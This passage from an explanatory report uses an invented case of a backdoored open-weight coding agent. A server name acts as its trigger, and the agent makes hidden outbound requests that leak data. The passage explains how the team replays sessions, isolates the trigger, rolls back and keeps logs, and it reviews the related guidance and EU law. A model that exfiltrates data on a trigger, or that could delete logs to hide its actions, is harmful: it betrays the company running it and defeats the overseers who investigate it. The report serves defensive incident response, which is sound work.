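In this invented example, a company downloads a compressed copy of an open-weight coding model from a public repository in March. It fine-tunes the copy on its own code and runs it as an agent. In October, while the agent is assigned to update some documentation, the firewall blocks its request to an unknown server.

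Many alerts like this have a harmless cause, such as a software package checking for updates, so the team does not yet know whether the model caused this one.

#### Preserving and replaying the input

The team disconnects the agent from the network and suspends its passwords and access keys. Before anyone restarts the agent, the team saves the whole session, including the prompts, the files the agent read, the output of its tools, its memory and the date on its clock. They also record the exact model version and settings.

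They then replay the session on an isolated machine with fake passwords and a simulated network. They run it 50 times in each of four set-ups:

| Model | Saved input | Runs with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Complete | 46 of 50 |
| Deployed model | Without the agent's memory | 47 of 50 |
| Downloaded copy, before fine-tuning | Complete | 45 of 50 |
| Developer's original release, compressed by the company | Complete | 0 of 50 |

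The request does not depend on the agent's memory, and it appeared before the company's own fine-tuning. The result in the fourth row makes ordinary compression an unlikely cause. The reference model makes the request in less than about 6% of runs, by the rule of three. The evidence therefore points to the downloaded copy.

Matsuoka notes that a backdoor, poisoned memory and prompt injection can all leave the same record of actions. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.) Changing one part of the set-up at a time helps tell them apart. If the reference model had made the request too, the team would have looked first for a hidden instruction in the files.

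#### Shortening the input

The team wants to find which of the saved session's 16,000 tokens lead to the request. They keep the system prompt and tool definitions, because the agent couldn't make any request without them. They cut the remaining text in half, run each half ten times, and keep whichever half still produces the request. Eleven rounds reduce 16,000 tokens to about eight and take at most 220 runs. Software testers use the same approach, called delta debugging, to find the part of a file that makes a program crash.

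Ten runs are plenty if the trigger works 90% of the time. If it works only 20% of the time, all ten runs would fail by chance in 11% of cases (0.8¹⁰), and the team would discard the half that contains the trigger. Thirty runs reduce this risk to 0.1%. If neither half produces the request, the trigger may have parts in both, so the team has to remove smaller pieces one at a time.

The text that remains is the name of a build server, "build-eu-07". It contains no instruction, which makes prompt injection very unlikely. The team confirms the result with a paired test on 200 new prompts, then tries similar names. The name "build-eu-08" sets off the same behavior about a third of the time, so this is a fuzzy trigger.

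#### Rolling back and searching the logs

The company has to start again from the developer's original release and repeat the fine-tuning. Returning to last month's model won't solve the problem, because every version since March comes from the same download. In the meantime, the company uses a different model or none.

Replacing the model may not be enough if an earlier command succeeded, because the new model could load the old model's poisoned memory. Matsuoka lists what else a defender needs to reset, depending on what the attack reached. These steps include rebuilding the agent's memory from records of known origin, restoring its startup settings, rebuilding its plugins, and revoking and reissuing its credentials.

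The team then searches the logs for the server's name, similar names and the address the agent tried to contact. It searches tool outputs as well as prompts, since no user typed the trigger. The name appears in 12 earlier sessions, and the agent made the request in nine of them. The firewall blocked seven of these requests, but two went through in June, before the company introduced the blocking rule. The team has to assume that the attacker obtained everything the agent could read in those two sessions.

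The search for the address also finds one session without any similar server name. The team replays this session too, because the model may have a second trigger.

Finally, the team adds the trigger, the similar names and some harmless names to the tests it runs after every update. The tests check for any unexpected request, because another version of the backdoor might use a different address. Passing them shows at most that the model doesn't have this trigger, and it may still have others. The company also reports the file to the repository so other people who downloaded it can search their own logs.

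### What a replay needs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one replay may not repeat what happened. If a backdoor works on only 2% of attempts, 50 replays have a 36% chance of missing it (0.98⁵⁰). Recording the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, lets the team repeat those choices. The answer may still differ, because different hardware or other requests the server is processing at the same time can slightly change the calculations.

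The team can avoid this problem if it has the weights and has saved the agent's output. It gives each model the saved text that comes before the suspicious command, then calculates the probability that the model would write that command next. If the deployed model gives the command a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it one in a billion, the difference is visible without any random sampling, and small differences in hardware will hardly affect it.

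Saved inputs have to include the content the agent received, since web pages and databases change. If a replay fetches a page again in October, the text that contained the trigger in June may be gone. The replay also has to run with the clock set to the original date. The company needs every model version it has used, which is a problem for customers of online services because the provider may withdraw an old version before they want to replay it.

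#### Storage and privacy

Text takes little storage space. If a service handles a million requests a day and each takes up 8 kilobytes, a year's text comes to about 2.9 terabytes before compression. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 50 complete versions take up 800 gigabytes.

Activations take up far more space than text. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces about 262 kilobytes per token at two bytes each. For requests of 2,000 tokens, that is 524 megabytes per request, or 524 terabytes a day at one million requests. It is much better to keep the text and weights, and recalculate the activations for the few requests under investigation.

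Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A coding agent's inputs can include passwords, unpublished code and customers' personal data, so a complete archive would be valuable to a thief. Removing sensitive details makes the archive safer but can remove the trigger, which might be a person's name or a server address. Deleting everything after 30 days would protect users, but in the example it would have erased the two successful requests from June.

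A company could encrypt complete inputs and keep them for a few months, with access limited to a few investigators, and keep flagged sessions for longer. It could keep a less detailed record of commands and network addresses for a year or more. That record would have revealed the two requests in June, although the team could not have replayed them without the full inputs. Matsuoka recommends storing logs where the model can't reach them and nobody can alter earlier entries, because a compromised agent could otherwise delete the evidence.

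### Official guidance and law

#### Microsoft's recommendations

Microsoft's November 2026 advice is the most specific about backdoors. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends repeating the comparison with the declared base after each update. Microsoft also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions.

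Zeng and colleagues also advise organisations that host or sell models to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone can download it, warn that a model that has passed an audit may still be unsafe, and test their agent platforms with backdoored models. Users should ask vendors for the declared base, a list of modifications and evidence of any audit, and should not treat a model's popularity as a sign of safety.

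In the hypothetical case, comparing the downloaded copy with the original in March might have revealed the backdoor, though compression makes an edit harder to see. Restricting outgoing traffic from the start would have stopped the requests in June whether or not anyone found the backdoor. Permissions and network rules are therefore a better place to start for a company with little expertise in examining weights. The recommendations include no threshold for how large a change in the weights should raise an alarm, and no time period for keeping logs.

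#### NIST

Guidance from the US standards institute NIST is voluntary. Its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in 2025, defines backdoor poisoning and describes defences such as cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting models, but does not provide a testing schedule. In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to monitor AI systems in production and plan for incidents, recovery and changes. The framework does not specify any test for backdoors.

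#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. A coding agent at an ordinary company would usually fall into neither group.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The dates for duties on general-purpose models did not change.

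| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Measures against data poisoning and model poisoning in high-risk systems, "where appropriate" | Postponed |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Keeping a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months | Postponed |
| Article 72 | Monitoring a high-risk system after it goes on the market | Little practical effect yet |
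| Article 55 | Adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies |

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a check for backdoors. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components, but only "where appropriate", which leaves the provider to decide what is appropriate for a particular system.

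Article 72 requires a provider to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime, according to Standard Intelligence's *Post market monitoring*. Article 72's legal position is less clear than Article 15's, because White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Even if Article 72 formally applies already, its purpose is to check continuing compliance with Chapter III requirements that don't yet apply.

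*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists two new prohibitions and a deadline that took effect on 2 December 2026. The prohibitions cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and the deadline applies to older systems that generate synthetic content. None of these changes concerns backdoors.

The amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also add a second way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system will count as compliant if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This amendment does not mention backdoors. None of the Act's provisions in the table sets a testing interval, a list of triggers to try or an acceptable rate of false alarms.

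Another amendment could make a model's origin easier to trace. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known failure modes and give the company access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may use its system in that way.

Companies that build high-risk systems must also have written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access the companies need. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Once this duty applies, a company that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model may need an agreement with the model's supplier, which will be difficult if the supplier is an anonymous account on a public repository.
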